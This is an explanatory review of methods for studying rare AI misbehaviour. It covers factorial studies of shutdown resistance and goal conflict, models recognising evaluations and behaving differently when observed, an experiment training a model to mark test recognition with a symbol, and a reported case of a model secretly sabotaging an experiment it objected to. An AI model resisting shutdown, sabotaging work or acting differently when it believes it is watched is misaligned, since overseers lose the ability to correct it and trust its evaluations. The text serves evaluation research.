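Researchers who study rare misbehaviour often revise a scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove one element and see whether the behaviour declines. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a model resists being shut down only in the twentieth version of a scenario. That version may work because of a lucky combination of details, or because the model happened to misbehave in a small batch of runs. Almost any edit will then seem to reduce the behaviour, including removing the threat of shutdown. Rerunning the unedited scenario would show whether the first batch was a fluke, but not whether the behaviour depends on that exact combination of details. Testing for that also requires editing something irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour declines just as much.

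This is the adversarial problem applied to whole scenarios. A model may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the researchers may have found one of many texts that can make it do almost anything. CHIVE also has a mild version of the problem, because it measures the original rate on the same responses in which the investigator noticed the behaviour, though its 50-point threshold makes a false result unlikely.

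Järviniemi and colleagues instead varied 12 factors independently, in 11 scenarios and with 23 models, and collected 628,653 samples. The factors included a conflict between the goals of the AI and those of the humans, a threat to replace it, the date and the names of formatting tags. They fitted

P(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂))

where b is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one factor. Effects in this formula multiply the odds, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as one from 33 to 50.

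Giving the AI a goal and putting its goals in conflict with those of the humans were among the changes with the largest effects. In 92 per cent of the cases where either change clearly affected a model's behaviour in a scenario, misbehaviour rose. A quirk of one scenario would not produce such consistent results. The names of the tags made very little difference, which suggests that these models do not respond strongly to every meaningless edit. However, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the scenarios to make misbehaviour more common, though they tested each adjustment on random combinations of factors to avoid favouring any one of them.

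### When an edit makes the scenario look artificial

A language model may act differently if it recognises that it is in a test, so an edit can change its behaviour by making the scenario look more or less like a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pairs of tasks that differ in details such as whether an email address ends in "@outlook.com" or "@example.com". The "@example.com" address suggests that nothing real is at stake. The paper warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

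The direction of the effect varies between models. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an added line told the model that safety researchers would review its response. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

This creates a problem for the most interesting edits. In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cited explicit threats to the AI 89 per cent of the time and contradictory instructions 97 per cent of the time when explaining why it judged scenarios to be tests. Adding a threat to find out whether an agent protects itself may therefore also reveal that the scenario is a test. Atrey and colleagues would call this a fat-hand edit, because it changes something else that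 matters. A useful control would make the scenario look equally artificial without threatening the AI.

More realistic surroundings may not be enough to stop an agent from suspecting a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes the realism of the environment, such as its tool responses, from the nature of the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that suspicion depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the surroundings look real. If so, a strange request could still raise suspicion even in a flawless imitation of a company's email system.

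Researchers often check whether a model suspects it is being tested by searching its reasoning for remarks about tests, but this misses many cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the newer model, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for the older one. However, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for the older one.

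Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning, which gave them a label for each response. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol's frequency rose from 5 per cent of answers to 94 per cent when the instructions stated that this was an evaluation. None of the three families of tools they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations, so investigators cannot yet filter out the runs affected by test recognition with confidence.

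How much this matters in practice is disputed. Researchers at Anthropic gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its scenarios were then judged more realistic in 32.8 per cent of comparisons, up from 4.6 per cent, but models' rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly. Donnelly and colleagues also cite experiments by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed open models' answers only slightly, if at all. But small effects from added remarks are hard to interpret, because a model may ignore sentences it would not have written itself.

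Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report a case that fits either view. In 11 of 20 runs in a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it stated a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. There are too few runs to detect a moderate effect, and the model may have recognised the test in some of those 8 runs without writing it down.
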